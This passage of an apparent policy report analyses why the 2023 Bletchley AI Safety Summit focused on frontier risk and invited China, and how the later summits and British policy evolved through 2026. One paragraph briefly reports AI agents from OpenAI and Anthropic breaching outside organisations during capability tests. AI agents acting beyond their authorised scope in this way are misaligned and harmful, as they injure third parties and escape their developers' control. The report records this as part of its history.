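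In an editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* disputes this, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it needs to be to merit attention. That principle is sound and justifies discussing extinction somewhere, but it does not show that a government should devote its only global AI summit to the most extreme risks and leave bias to less publicized forums.

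The record only partly supports the critics. CSIS reported that most of the civil society groups in London for the summit met at the British Library because they had not been invited to Bletchley Park. But the UK government had invited the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, both known for work on present harms. The delegates were not uniformly alarmed either, and concluded that current systems were "relatively easily controlled".

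The large firms did not all gain either. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* report that participants warned that nobody can withdraw an open-access model with dangerous capabilities after its release. CSIS thought this scepticism about open-access models was aimed almost entirely at Meta's Llama 2. The scepticism favoured companies that kept their models closed, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and put Meta, a much larger company, at a disadvantage.

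### Whether jobs or bias would have fitted as well

We can test the general theories by imagining that Sunak's November 2023 summit had been about a different subject. The table shows how easily someone could have explained that summit afterwards.

| Theory | A summit on jobs | A summit on bias |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple streams | Chatbots reveal a problem, experts have training schemes ready, and a weak economy makes ministers receptive | Unfair automated decisions are the problem, specialists have refined their proposals for years, and ministers want the public to trust AI |
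| Punctuated equilibrium | AI's image changes from a source of growth to a threat to work, and trade unions and artists enter the debate | A harder fit, because the established specialists already worked on bias and no newcomers displaced them |

Multiple streams theory would explain a summit on jobs as well as it explains one on frontier risk. It would explain a summit on bias even better, because British specialists had done the most preparation on that subject. It therefore doesn't explain why the summit covered only frontier risk. Punctuated equilibrium theory would explain a summit on bias less well, so it helps explain why bias was left out, but it doesn't explain why the summit covered frontier risk rather than jobs.

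Invented numbers show how little this is worth. Suppose that in June 2023 a follower of Baumgartner and Jones gave bias a 10 per cent chance of being the main subject, and jobs, disinformation and frontier risk 30 per cent each. A follower of Kingdon gave bias 40 per cent and the others 20 per cent each. The likelihood ratio in favour of punctuated equilibrium is then

0.30 ÷ 0.20 = 1.5

which is a straw in the wind. It would have been exactly the same if the summit had been about jobs.

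Realism explains why the summit limited its discussion of misuse to non-state actors, but only if we already assume that rival states would attend and discuss it. Domestic politics explains the scope less well, because a prime minister seeking votes had more reason to focus the summit on jobs, and one seeking a legacy could have chosen medicine. None of the general theories predicted the scope.

An observer who ignored the rival theories and followed appointments could have better predicted the summit's scope. By the end of June 2023, Sunak had cited the extinction warning and appointed Hogarth, while Clifford was recruiting people who worried about the same danger. That made frontier risk the most likely subject. An observer using Kingdon's theory would have looked for the people who influenced the Prime Minister, but the theory would also have fitted the different summit that might have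 followed if Sunak had appointed a trade unionist or a discrimination lawyer that June.

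## Why China was invited and why it came

China's attendance at Bletchley Park depended on decisions by two governments, which may have had different reasons. Britain invited China despite objections from allies and Conservative MPs, and China sent a vice-minister two weeks after the United States tightened its controls on chip sales to China.

### From "like-minded countries" to an invitation

In its June announcement, the UK government promised that the summit would bring together "key countries". It used "likeminded allies" only for the partners Sunak wanted in developing an international framework. The announcement therefore doesn't clearly support journalists' later description of the summit as a meeting of allies that Britain opened to China. The narrower plan came from what Downing Street told reporters. On 8 June, Devlin (2023) wrote in *Invite China to your AI summit, senior Tory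 MPs tell Rishi Sunak* that Downing Street had spoken only of inviting like-minded countries, which suggested that it would leave China out.

Sunak then took the same line. On 4 July the Liaison Committee, made up of House of Commons committee chairs, asked him whether the summit would be open to all nations, like the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to The Independent's *World ‘a long way’ from alliance on AI, Sunak says*, he replied that it would bring together people who thought about AI "in a similar way", and that it was sensible to talk to like-minded countries first. Britain therefore did change course when it invited China, but it departed from a stated preference rather than a published guest list.

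Britain was already under pressure to include China by then. Tobias Ellwood and Alicia Kearns, the Conservative chairs of the Commons defence and foreign affairs committees, told Devlin that Britain needed to involve it. In July, The National's *Rishi Sunak urged to invite China to global AI regulation summit* covered another appeal. In August, The National (2023) reported that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wanted Britain and the United States to join forces with China. He thought China was restraining AI while the West stood by.

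The fullest early case for inviting China came from a workshop that the Centre for the Governance of AI held soon after the announcement, without government involvement. In *What Should the Global Summit on AI Safety Try to Accomplish?*, Garfinkel and Heim report that several participants saw the summit as a brief opportunity to include China. These participants argued that the G7 and the OECD would leave China out by default, and that Beijing would accept rules more readily if it had helped to write them. They added that China's own AI policy was still taking shape and might soon be settled. One participant disagreed, because Chinese officials might make the meeting less productive. Garfinkel and Heim thought that side meetings among fewer countries could partly address this concern, and Britain eventually arranged something similar.

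On 10 August the government named Matt Clifford and Jonathan Black, a senior official, as Sunak's representatives for the summit. The law firm Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) still listed China's participation as an open question. Later that month the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, citing British and Japanese government sources, reported that Britain was keen to invite China and that Japan had told Britain it would not support this. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times relayed the report before James Cleverly, the foreign secretary, visited Beijing on 30 August. Britain was therefore interested in inviting China before his trip, the first by a British foreign secretary in five years, though the trip may have helped turn that interest into an offer.

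In September the press revealed that police had arrested a parliamentary researcher on suspicion of spying for China. He said he was innocent. The Financial Times reported that the arrest took place in March. *Sunak government politicizing AI if it hosts summit without Beijing's full participation* (2023), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, instead dated it to just before Sunak met the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, on 10 September, and doubted that the timing was a coincidence. The Guardian then reported that Sunak was considering keeping Chinese officials out of half the summit for fear of espionage.

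The government confirmed the invitation on 19 September. Cleverly said that Britain could not protect the public from AI's risks if it excluded one of the leading nations in the technology (Hughes 2023, *China invited to Sunak's AI summit despite Westminster spy row*). When reporters asked whether China now counted as like-minded, Sunak's spokesman did not answer directly. He called China an authoritarian country and "a significant challenge", and said Britain should engage with it only when doing so served British interests.

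The spying case is modest evidence against the explanation that ministers invited China mainly to improve relations with Beijing. If that had been their main aim, the row would have been a good reason to drop the idea, but they confirmed the invitation within about two weeks. They may already have told Beijing, though, in which case withdrawing would have caused a second row.

### A divided Conservative Party

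The loudest protest came five weeks later, when Liz Truss wrote to Sunak that she was "deeply disturbed" by the invitation and asked him to cancel it, according to Forrest and Devlin (2023), in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China*. She argued that Beijing used technology to oppress its people, that it saw AI as a tool of state control, and that nobody could reasonably expect it to honour the summit's agreements. She also reminded him that Britain had decided to remove the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G network. Iain Duncan Smith, a former party leader, said the government's stance smelled of appeasement.

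Other Conservatives who wanted a tougher policy on China supported the invitation. Bob Seely, a member of the foreign affairs committee, called it "broadly good news". He accepted that China might watch what everyone else was doing and then go its own way, but did not want to shut it out before the conversation had started. Along with Ellwood and Kearns, he was one of three MPs with an interest in defence or foreign policy who sided with Sunak. The party's China specialists were split, so the invitation probably did Sunak less political harm than Truss's letter alone would suggest. That makes it weaker evidence against an electoral motive than it would have been if the whole party had objected.

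Air Street Press, an investor's blog, made the case against inviting China at more length. It argued that Chinese AI rules existed mainly to protect the Communist Party's control of information, and that China had tried for years to move internet standard-setting to a UN body where only governments could negotiate. It also argued that democracies should first agree among themselves on what they wanted to govern, which they had not yet done. This last argument is the hardest to answer, because a rival who takes part can exploit disagreements among allies. But it applies mainly to a summit that writes rules, and Bletchley wrote none. Truss's point about broken promises is limited in the same way, because the declaration required so little that China could hardly violate it.

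### What the allies wanted

Japan had the clearest objection. It was leading the G7's work on AI and, according to Nikkei, thought the G7 should reach some agreement of its own before China was brought into top-level talks. Japan had also heard proposals for separate meetings, one of them limited to the G7. Cui Hongjian, a Chinese foreign-policy scholar, told Global Times that Japan really wanted to be the only Asian country in the discussion. He offered no evidence, but Japan could have had both motives.

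The American and European positions are less certain. Air Street Press mentioned reports in September that China would attend "in some capacity" over the objections of the EU, the United States and Japan. China Daily also attributed the offer of a limited role to Washington, though a Chinese state newspaper would tend to blame Washington anyway. By 21 October, however, a senior British minister had told Bloomberg, in *Sunak’s AI Guest List Risks Falling Short as Leaders Hold Back* (2023), that the United States had supported Britain's efforts and was prepared to leave it the tricky task of bringing nations together. Gina Raimondo, the American commerce secretary, later shared the opening stage with China's delegate.

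The US objection may never have been as firm as the September reports implied, or the plan to keep China out of some sessions may have satisfied US officials. Either way, the United States tolerated an invitation it had not asked for. That fits poorly with the idea that the strongest state chose the guests, though the United States may well have influenced which sessions they could attend.

### Whether Wu attended the second day

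Forrest and Devlin reported before the summit that Britain would not invite Chinese officials to the second day, 2 November. China's delegate, Wu Zhaohui, was absent from that day's official handshakes and group photograph, and the UK government did not list China among the countries in the testing agreement. But on 3 November the Chinese science ministry said that Wu had attended a ministerial meeting the day before, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting Even Though UK Did Not Acknowledge* (2023). A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries. When a journalist asked Sunak why he had excluded China from the final day, he said only that he had achieved the outcome he wanted. Later that month, Horsfall wrote in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Chinese officials had attended both days but that Britain had not invited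 them to a public meeting on safety and security risks.

These accounts are compatible, because the second day had several meetings. Sunak convened a small group of governments and companies. Michelle Donelan was due to lead separate meetings of ministers, and the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), a set of summaries by the chairs, covers a roundtable led by the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden. Wu could have attended one of these other meetings without joining Sunak's group. He was also junior to the leaders in the photograph, which Reuters mentioned as a possible reason he was not in it.

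The Chinese ministry had an interest in denying that Britain had shut its minister out, so its statement alone does not settle the question. Britain's reaction makes the statement more credible. Sunak was under attack for being too welcoming to Beijing, and if Wu had stayed away on the second day, a spokesperson could have ended the speculation by saying so. Wu therefore probably attended at least one closed session on 2 November, although identifying which would require an attendance list.

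Dowden had told Bloomberg TV the day before that some sessions were for like-minded countries and might not be appropriate for China. Britain thus kept the plan Sunak had described in July as part of the second day, and added a larger meeting before it.

### Why Beijing accepted

Beijing's reasons are harder to trace than London's, because most of the evidence is public statements by officials and state newspapers. In an editorial on 17 September, China Daily demanded that Britain make China a full participant and warned that Washington would otherwise use the summit to impose its own rules on AI. Two days later, Hughes reported that Sunak's representatives were discussing with China how it would take part. Later that week, Dowden told the Financial Times that the conversations had been positive.

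Black and Clifford had about six weeks between the public invitation and the summit, and China's attendance was in doubt for nearly all of that time. Bloomberg reported on 21 October that President Xi Jinping would send delegates. On 26 October Sunak said that China had accepted but that he could not be completely certain it would come. As late as 30 October, Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) suggested that Beijing was leaving itself room to withdraw at the last minute.

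The main reason for doubt was that on 17 October the US Department of Commerce tightened its year-old restrictions on selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them (Henshall 2023, *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, in TIME). China's foreign ministry accused the US of violating principles of fair competition and a market economy. The next day Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment in foreign infrastructure. The initiative called for countries to collaborate on governing AI and opposed "unilateral coercive measures", which Chatham House took as a reference to the American controls. Officials are unlikely to have drafted it overnight, so it was probably also a response to the earlier restrictions.

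China Daily (2023) summarised the initiative as a list of principles: all countries, whatever their size or political system, have a right to develop and use AI; companies should respect the laws of the countries they sell to; governments should stop terrorists from abusing the technology; and the major powers should be careful with its military uses.

Wu gave much the same message at Bletchley on 1 November. In the official translation that Reuters quoted, he said countries had "equal rights to develop and use AI" and should share knowledge and make AI available on open-source terms. He offered more dialogue on safety and support for an international mechanism. Hong Kong's public broadcaster, RTHK, reported in *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023) that he also called for a risk-based testing system and said AI must always remain under human control. *China calls for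 AI safety cooperation at summit*, from the state news agency Xinhua, highlighted the delegation's request for more representation of developing countries.

Some of the remarks, including those on testing and human control, responded directly to the British agenda. The rest challenged US policy. Bill Drexel, of the Center for a New American Security, told Henshall that the line about equal rights alluded to the chip controls, and that China benefited from the open release of models, which some in the West had begun to question. Raimondo, whose department had issued the new controls two weeks earlier, was on the same stage. Because a US ally hosted the summit, Beijing could address an audience there that it could not reach at the Belt and Road Forum.

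Accepting also carried little risk. Wu was a vice-minister, so Xi had not staked his own standing on the meeting. A draft of the Declaration was circulating by 21 October, so Beijing probably knew what it would have to sign before it finally committed itself. Staying away would have confirmed its own newspapers' complaint that the United States and its allies were writing the rules without it.

Chinese officials may also have feared the risks. On 26 October several Chinese academics, including the prominent computer scientist Andrew Yao, co-wrote a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel thought they might have cleared it with officials, since the authorities do not usually welcome petitions. If so, he thought, either the government was worried or it hoped that talk of safety would buy China time to catch up. Either motive could explain why China attended the summit, signed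 the declaration and said that humans must keep control. Singer (2024), in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier*, cites later statements by senior leaders and a Communist Party decision linking AI safety to national security. These make real concern more plausible, but it may have developed after the summit.

Drexel reported that American diplomats often accuse China of making cooperation on shared problems, such as climate or space debris, depend on its wider rivalry with the United States. If they are right, the new chip controls should have kept Wu at home. Robert Trager of Oxford University expected that rivals could cooperate on narrow matters without better relations, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they agreed in 1968 to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Wu's attendance counts against the diplomats' view and for Trager's, but only slightly, because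 giving a speech and a signature is much easier than agreeing to nuclear safeguards.

### A risk that crosses borders

Sunak defended the invitation with an argument that falls outside the four families of theory. On 26 October he argued that no strategy for AI could be serious unless it included an attempt to involve every country at the forefront of the technology. This is a *functional* explanation, which holds that states cooperate in a certain form because the problem requires it. Robert Keohane gave the best-known version in *After Hegemony* (1984), arguing that self-interested governments create international institutions to do things they cannot easily do alone, such as sharing reliable information and checking on each other's promises. On this view, the problem should also determine who needs to take part.

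Some invented numbers show why one missing country can matter so much. Suppose that three countries build the most advanced models, and that each has a 10 per cent chance over some period of letting out a system that causes a global disaster. Safeguards would cut a country's chance to 1 per cent. The chance of at least one disaster is then

no country adopts safeguards: 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent

two countries adopt them: 1 − 0.99² × 0.9 ≈ 12 per cent

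all three adopt them: 1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 per cent

If two of three countries are careful, most of the remaining danger comes from the third. Bias in hiring software is different, because a British regulator can protect British applicants whatever happens in Shanghai. Huw Roberts made the same distinction in RUSI's *Countdown to the AI Safety Summit*. He argued that like-minded countries were already cooperating on many harms of AI in forums without China, but that safeguards against, for example, help with biological weapons would fail if people could get the same help from a Chinese system. Jonathan Berry, the minister for AI, said in City A.M.'s *UK minister* that a world with one Chinese method of ensuring safety and another everywhere else "would not be safe".

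The functional case for inviting China is good, but it was just as good in June. In his evidence of 4 July, Sunak said that AI "doesn't respect national borders", and gave this as a reason for like-minded countries to exchange information. He also said that people should take existential risk seriously. He had accepted both premises of the argument but had not yet concluded that China should be invited. Something else must have changed over the following weeks. Perhaps he was getting different advice, frontier risk was receiving more emphasis, or he had revised his estimate of whether Beijing would come.

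The second day is also hard to explain on the functional view. If a dangerous model is equally dangerous wherever someone builds it, Chinese developers should have been among the first to join an agreement on testing. Britain invited Beijing to discuss the danger but then arranged testing with closer partners. Keohane's followers could rightly reply that states need some trust before they share sensitive work, but then the danger alone did not determine who took part.

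### How much the change of plan proves

Britain's move from "like-minded countries" to an invitation for China looks like strong support for Sunak's own explanation. The rule of odds gives a more cautious answer. Take two rival accounts:

- Account A: the government wanted to reduce the danger, and concluded that this required every leading developer.
- Account B: the government wanted an event that would raise Britain's standing.

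The evidence, E, has two steps. The government first spoke of like-minded countries, and by 19 September it had invited China. The probabilities that follow are illustrative. Under A the first step is rather surprising, because a government with that aim should have wanted China from the beginning, so it gets 0.3. Under B it gets 0.5, since a host looking for prestige needed American backing and announced its plan in Washington. Given that start, a government acting on A had good reason to correct the omission (0.7). One acting on B might like a more global event, but would hesitate to annoy Japan and its own MPs (0.3). Multiplying the two steps gives

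P(E given A) = 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21

P(E given B) = 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15

likelihood ratio = 0.21 ÷ 0.15 = 1.4

If the two accounts were equally likely at the start, the probability of A rises from 50 to 58 per cent. Counting only the invitation would give a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3, and a probability of 70 per cent for A, but this ignores the June and July statements, which are harder to explain under A.

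The result also moves a good deal with the assumptions.

| Assumption | P(E given A) | P(E given B) | Ratio | A, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 0.21 | 0.15 | 1.4 | 58% |
| Under A, Sunak avoided mentioning China at first to keep allies on side (first step 0.6) | 0.42 | 0.15 | 2.8 | 74% |
| Under B, China's presence would add greatly to Britain's prestige (second step 0.6) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.7 | 41% |

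Each of these changes is reasonable, and if both are right the ratio returns to 1.4. The result also depends on the starting odds. A reader who initially thought B three times as likely as A would end at about 32 per cent for A. The change of plan is therefore weak evidence, and even which theory it favours depends on how much prestige a Chinese delegation could bring.

Britain's treatment of China at the summit is better evidence about the prestige motive. A host that wanted China mainly for show should have shown it off, and on the first day Britain did, with Wu speaking in the opening session. The next day the government would not confirm that Wu was in the building, though Sunak stressed in his closing speech that both the United States and China had signed. The refusal could be explained by fear of further criticism at home, but it suggests that China's presence brought the government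 as much embarrassment as prestige. The two accounts can both be true, since a prime minister may believe that dealing with a danger requires China and also enjoy being the one who got it to attend.

### Which theory expected a Chinese delegation

None of the four families of theories would have led an observer in 2022 to expect Britain to invite China. On the functional view, if a government holds a summit on dangers that any advanced developer could unleash on everyone, it has a strong reason to invite every country with such developers. By the summer of 2023 that condition was close to being met. Participants in Garfinkel and Heim's workshop advised inviting China before the government decided to, though one of them disagreed. Kingdon's theory requires earlier discussion of the idea, and the workshop is an example of it, but no evidence links the workshop to the decision in Downing Street.

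Sunak's July evidence is hard to reconcile with the attention theories. If a leader's view of an issue determined his guest list, Sunak should have been speaking of China by July, when he was already speaking of existential risk. Domestic politics explains the invitation little better, because it divided his party and few voters were watching. It mainly helps explain the awkward arrangements for the second day.

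Realism explains the limits on China's participation better than it explains the invitation. Realists expect rivals to talk freely but share little, which also fits Beijing's decision to attend. Attending took a vice-minister's time and gave China a platform to oppose the chip controls. But realists could have explained a refusal just as easily, as a protest against those controls.

The most probable explanation of the invitation is that the British government had chosen a danger that was hard to justify discussing without China, and that ministers also liked the idea of Britain bringing the United States and China together. Concern about rivalry and espionage then limited the invitation. This account is weakest on the period between 4 July and late August, when the government changed its mind. A note from those weeks recording who argued for inviting China, and why, would be better evidence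 than all the speeches ministers later gave defending the decision.

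## Whether the change lasted: the later summits as a test

Anyone explaining the Bletchley summit already knows when it took place, what it covered and that China came, and can fit an explanation to those facts. The years afterwards are a fairer test, because the general theories also have implications for that period and were written long before the Paris and New Delhi summits.

If Baumgartner and Jones are right that a burst of change gives way to a new stable arrangement, later summits should have kept frontier risk as their subject, and the new institute should have carried on with small adjustments until another shock. Downs would expect public interest to fade while some institutions survived. Kingdon's theory implies that the policy window closed within months, after which people with other concerns could use the summit format for their own problems. Realists would expect cooperation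 to decay as the United States and China competed harder. If Sunak held the summit for domestic political gain, the next government had little reason to keep it going.

A smaller, vaguer summit in 2025 would have fit most of these theories, so that outcome alone could not show which was right. The details of the decline are more useful, particularly whether the meetings shrank or only changed subject, and whether the change followed domestic elections or rivalry between states.

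### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

| | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 | New Delhi, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title | AI Seoul Summit | AI Action Summit | AI Impact Summit |
| Convener | South Korea and Britain | France, with India as co-chair | India |
| Scope | Safety, innovation and inclusion | Investment, practical uses, jobs and the environment, with safety as one strand | "People, Planet and Progress", with safety as the subject of one working group in seven |
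| Signatories or attendance | Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU the ministers' statement | 58 countries signed; Britain and the United States refused | Delegations came from more than 100 countries |
| China | Signed neither text | Sent a vice-premier and signed | The American delegation presented AI as a race against China |

The Seoul summit still resembled Bletchley, but it was a weak test of whether the initiative could outlast Sunak's premiership. Britain co-hosted it and he was still in office, though he called the general election on the summit's second day.

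The larger change came in Paris. More than 1,000 people took part, and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told them that the biggest risk was missing out. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the event a "missed opportunity". Civil society groups had used the same phrase about Bletchley, for the opposite reason. The New Delhi summit was larger still, with a trade exhibition of more than 300 stands.

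The meetings therefore grew even as frontier risk stopped being their main subject. This counts against the simplest reading of Downs, in which people tire of a subject, and fits Hilgartner and Bosk better, since they expected people to keep redefining a problem. It also counts against a new equilibrium, because frontier risk was the main business of the series for fifteen months at most. Baumgartner and Jones studied policy communities within one country, whereas each summit had a new host with its own specialists, so their theory may not apply here. In that case, a stable series would not have supported it either.

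Kingdon's theory does better here, because a summit is easy to attach to a new problem. France used the format to attract investment, and India used it to argue for wider access to the technology. South Korea and France were known to be the next two hosts by the end of the Bletchley summit, so an observer could have used the theory to predict that the summits' purpose would change, but not how.

The list of hosts also supports the status-based version of realism. Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the next two as Switzerland and, in 2028, the United Arab Emirates. Neither the United States nor China has hosted or is due to host any of the six summits. This counts against the view that great powers create international institutions to serve themselves, since they have shown little interest in this one while smaller states have sought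 to host it.

### Two refusals in Paris

Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris statement for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, and told other governments not to work on AI with authoritarian regimes, which many people took to mean China. The British government complained that the text did too little about global governance and national security.

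A realist would expect a speech like Vance's from a state that feared losing its lead, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled one of OpenAI's best. But Donald Trump had replaced Joe Biden three weeks earlier, and he might have rejected such a text whatever China was doing. The signatures also fit realism poorly. China signed alongside France, Germany, Japan and Canada, so the statement did not divide the world into an American camp and a Chinese one.

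The most defensible realist forecast, given earlier, was that rivals would sign general statements and avoid sharing anything sensitive. Contrary to that forecast, China did not sign in Seoul and the United States did not sign in Paris. A realist can correctly reply that states lose as little by refusing a text with no effects as by signing it, but then realism cannot predict whether they will sign.

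Britain's motive is harder to determine. Its stated reason was that the Paris text was weak on security. A government that still thought of AI in Bletchley's terms would have believed this, but it was also a good, respectable excuse for a government anxious not to annoy a new American president. Britain was about equally likely to give this reason in either case, so the reason does little to show which motive the government had.

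### The institute and the scientific report

Three days after the Paris summit, the British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, by then technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference. He presented it as a renewed focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

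Fraud and child abuse are popular concerns, so the new description moved a little in the direction Downs's theory suggests. The institute's work changed less. It kept testing models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, and its most prominent warning in 2026 was about loss of control, which Kyle's examples left out.

The institute also kept its funding. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), an Associated Press report, put the American equivalent's budget at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had just succeeded Keir Starmer as prime minister, abolished the technology department and moved the institute into a new office serving the prime minister and cabinet. Two Labour prime ministers have now kept a body that a Conservative founded. Of all the expectations tested in this report, the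 expectation that the institute would be abandoned failed most clearly.

The scientific report that governments commissioned at Bletchley also lasted. Yoshua Bengio and 95 other experts published the first *International AI Safety Report* in January 2025, and a second full edition followed in February 2026, shortly before the New Delhi summit. Alongside misuse and malfunction, the report covered systemic risks, including job losses and AI's use of energy and water, which Bletchley had left to others or not mentioned. The experts published the second edition even though the United States withheld its support, a loss that would have done more damage to a testing agreement than to a summary of research.

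Both attention theories predicted that the new institutions would survive, but the record also shows that the parts of Bletchley with staff and a budget outlasted the part that depended on the next host's priorities.

### Alarm returns in 2026

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, broke into the company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI gave its account in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations in badly configured tests. These breaches had real victims, whereas in 2023 the fear that AI systems might escape their developers' control had rested mainly on argument.

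By November, British public bodies were giving warnings too. Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that the National Cyber Security Centre had told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years. The governor of the Bank of England wanted more international cooperation on testing new models. A cyber-attack then forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the speed of the attack pointed to AI tools. However, IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* (2026) noted that investigators had not established who was responsible.

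Burnham found it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue's salience had grown since July, according to HeadTopics' *UK PM Burnham warns AI could outpace human control* (2026). A politician's impression is weaker evidence than a poll, but it suggests something more than the occasional revival of interest that Downs allowed for. The alarm about AI came before the incidents, so people had more incidents to react to in the second wave of attention than in the first.

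### A coalition at Évian and a channel to Beijing

Renewed attention did not at first lead to anything like Bletchley. On 17 June, shortly before the break-ins, the G7 leaders had lunch with AI executives at Évian in France. Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led coalition to set rules for AI. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reported Canadian support but no binding outcome. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) also named Sam Altman as one of the proposers. Exame's *No G7, Amodei e Hassabis pedem coalizão liderada pelos EUA* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times and CNBC, described him only as supporting Amodei's appeal for countries to work together.

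According to Exame, Amodei wanted democracies to cooperate in keeping the most advanced tools from malicious actors. This is closer to the meeting of like-minded countries that Sunak first preferred than to the summit he held. It is disputed whether the three executives suggested a British summit in May 2023. If they did, two of them wanted a different leader three years later. But they had an obvious reason to seek Washington's favour at Évian. Chan (2026) reported in *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* that the Trump administration had barred all non-Americans from Anthropic's two most advanced models the week before, and that the company had shut off every customer to comply.

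This event fits the realist worry about dependence better than nearly all others in this history. Financial Express' *Inside G7 Summit's AI talks* quotes Emmanuel Macron calling the decision "a bad thing" in certain respects. Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney backed the idea of an American-led coalition and urged countries not to rely on only a few suppliers.

Realists would have had more trouble explaining what Washington did next. In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to what the White House called a Super Intelligence Dialogue. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that it was due to meet by November. China called the talks an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026). Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said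 in a speech quoted in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, that the talks were meant to let each side warn the other quickly of serious incidents, and that the two sides expected to exchange "best practices" for testing advanced models before release.

Britain kept China out of the discussion of pre-release testing at Bletchley. Rivalry had hardly eased since then. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that American officials tightened restrictions on technology sales to China days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. China still promised more cooperation on AI. Similarly, Wu Zhaohui attended the Bletchley summit despite the new chip controls of October 2023. These are only two cases, but both count against the idea that cooperation on AI safety falls as competition rises.

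The functional explanation fits better. A channel for warning about accidents is the kind of arrangement Keohane described, and it came within weeks of the first serious accidents. But the leaders were also bargaining over tariffs and farm exports and wanted agreements to announce, so talks on AI may have been an easy addition. Much of what they agreed was also still a promise. Bessent told CNBC in November that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement after the talks included this.

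At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump meanwhile opposed "any form of globalist regulation", as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Refusing global rules while opening a private line to his main rival is consistent with cheap talk, with Mearsheimer's scepticism about institutions and with a real fear of accidents.

### Geneva and Manchester

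The series that began at Bletchley continues separately. Its next meeting is in Geneva on 21–22 June 2027, under the motto "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is in charge of delivering the Swiss government's aims, which NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026) lists as prosperity for all and the trustworthy, safe use of AI. The Swiss also want "stable and effective processes" for governing AI, according to Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026). These plans, which Swiss officials published in July and August, give safety a higher priority than the Paris summit did, but they are not organised around catastrophic risk.

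Britain has returned to that idea in the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, whose presidency it takes over for 2027. In September 2026 Burnham told the UN General Assembly that he would use the presidency to seek one set of global standards for frontier AI, with Britain as an "honest broker". Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* described this as likely to bring him into conflict with Trump, who had told the same assembly hours earlier that he would resist attempts to restrain the technology. Burnham tried to limit the damage by also announcing a partnership with the United States, reported in Diena.lt's *Andy Burnhamas*, to protect critical infrastructure with AI.

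Two months later Burnham explained what the plan would contain to the parliamentary committee that had questioned Sunak about his guest list in July 2023. He wants a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails, which the Prime Minister's Office set out in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026): humans can see when AI is going wrong and step in; developers are open about risks and report incidents; independent experts check how developers manage those risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The AI Security Institute had warned him by letter, while stating much uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them. He had also questioned Amodei and Hassabis about the danger two days before.

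The resemblance to 2023 is close. A British prime minister consulted the same two laboratory heads, put loss of control first and offered his country as the place where rivals could agree. He also committed himself before settling the subject. In October, between the two speeches, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree which risks its rules should address. Sunak's government had also committed itself before settling the subject, which gives some support to the two-step coupling that Kingdon's followers describe.

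Bletchley was a special event for which Britain drew up the guest list. The G20 already includes China, so Britain doesn't have to decide whether to invite it, and its members negotiate over a whole year. The compact would also place a greater burden on companies than the Bletchley Declaration did, because it involves incident reports and outside checks. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) judged that Britain could lead on guardrails through the G20 but needed the United States and China on board. Those two governments arranged in 2026 to discuss extreme risks from AI without Britain, whereas in 2023 a British summit was the main place where they discussed them in front of others.

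### What Burnham's initiative implies about Sunak's

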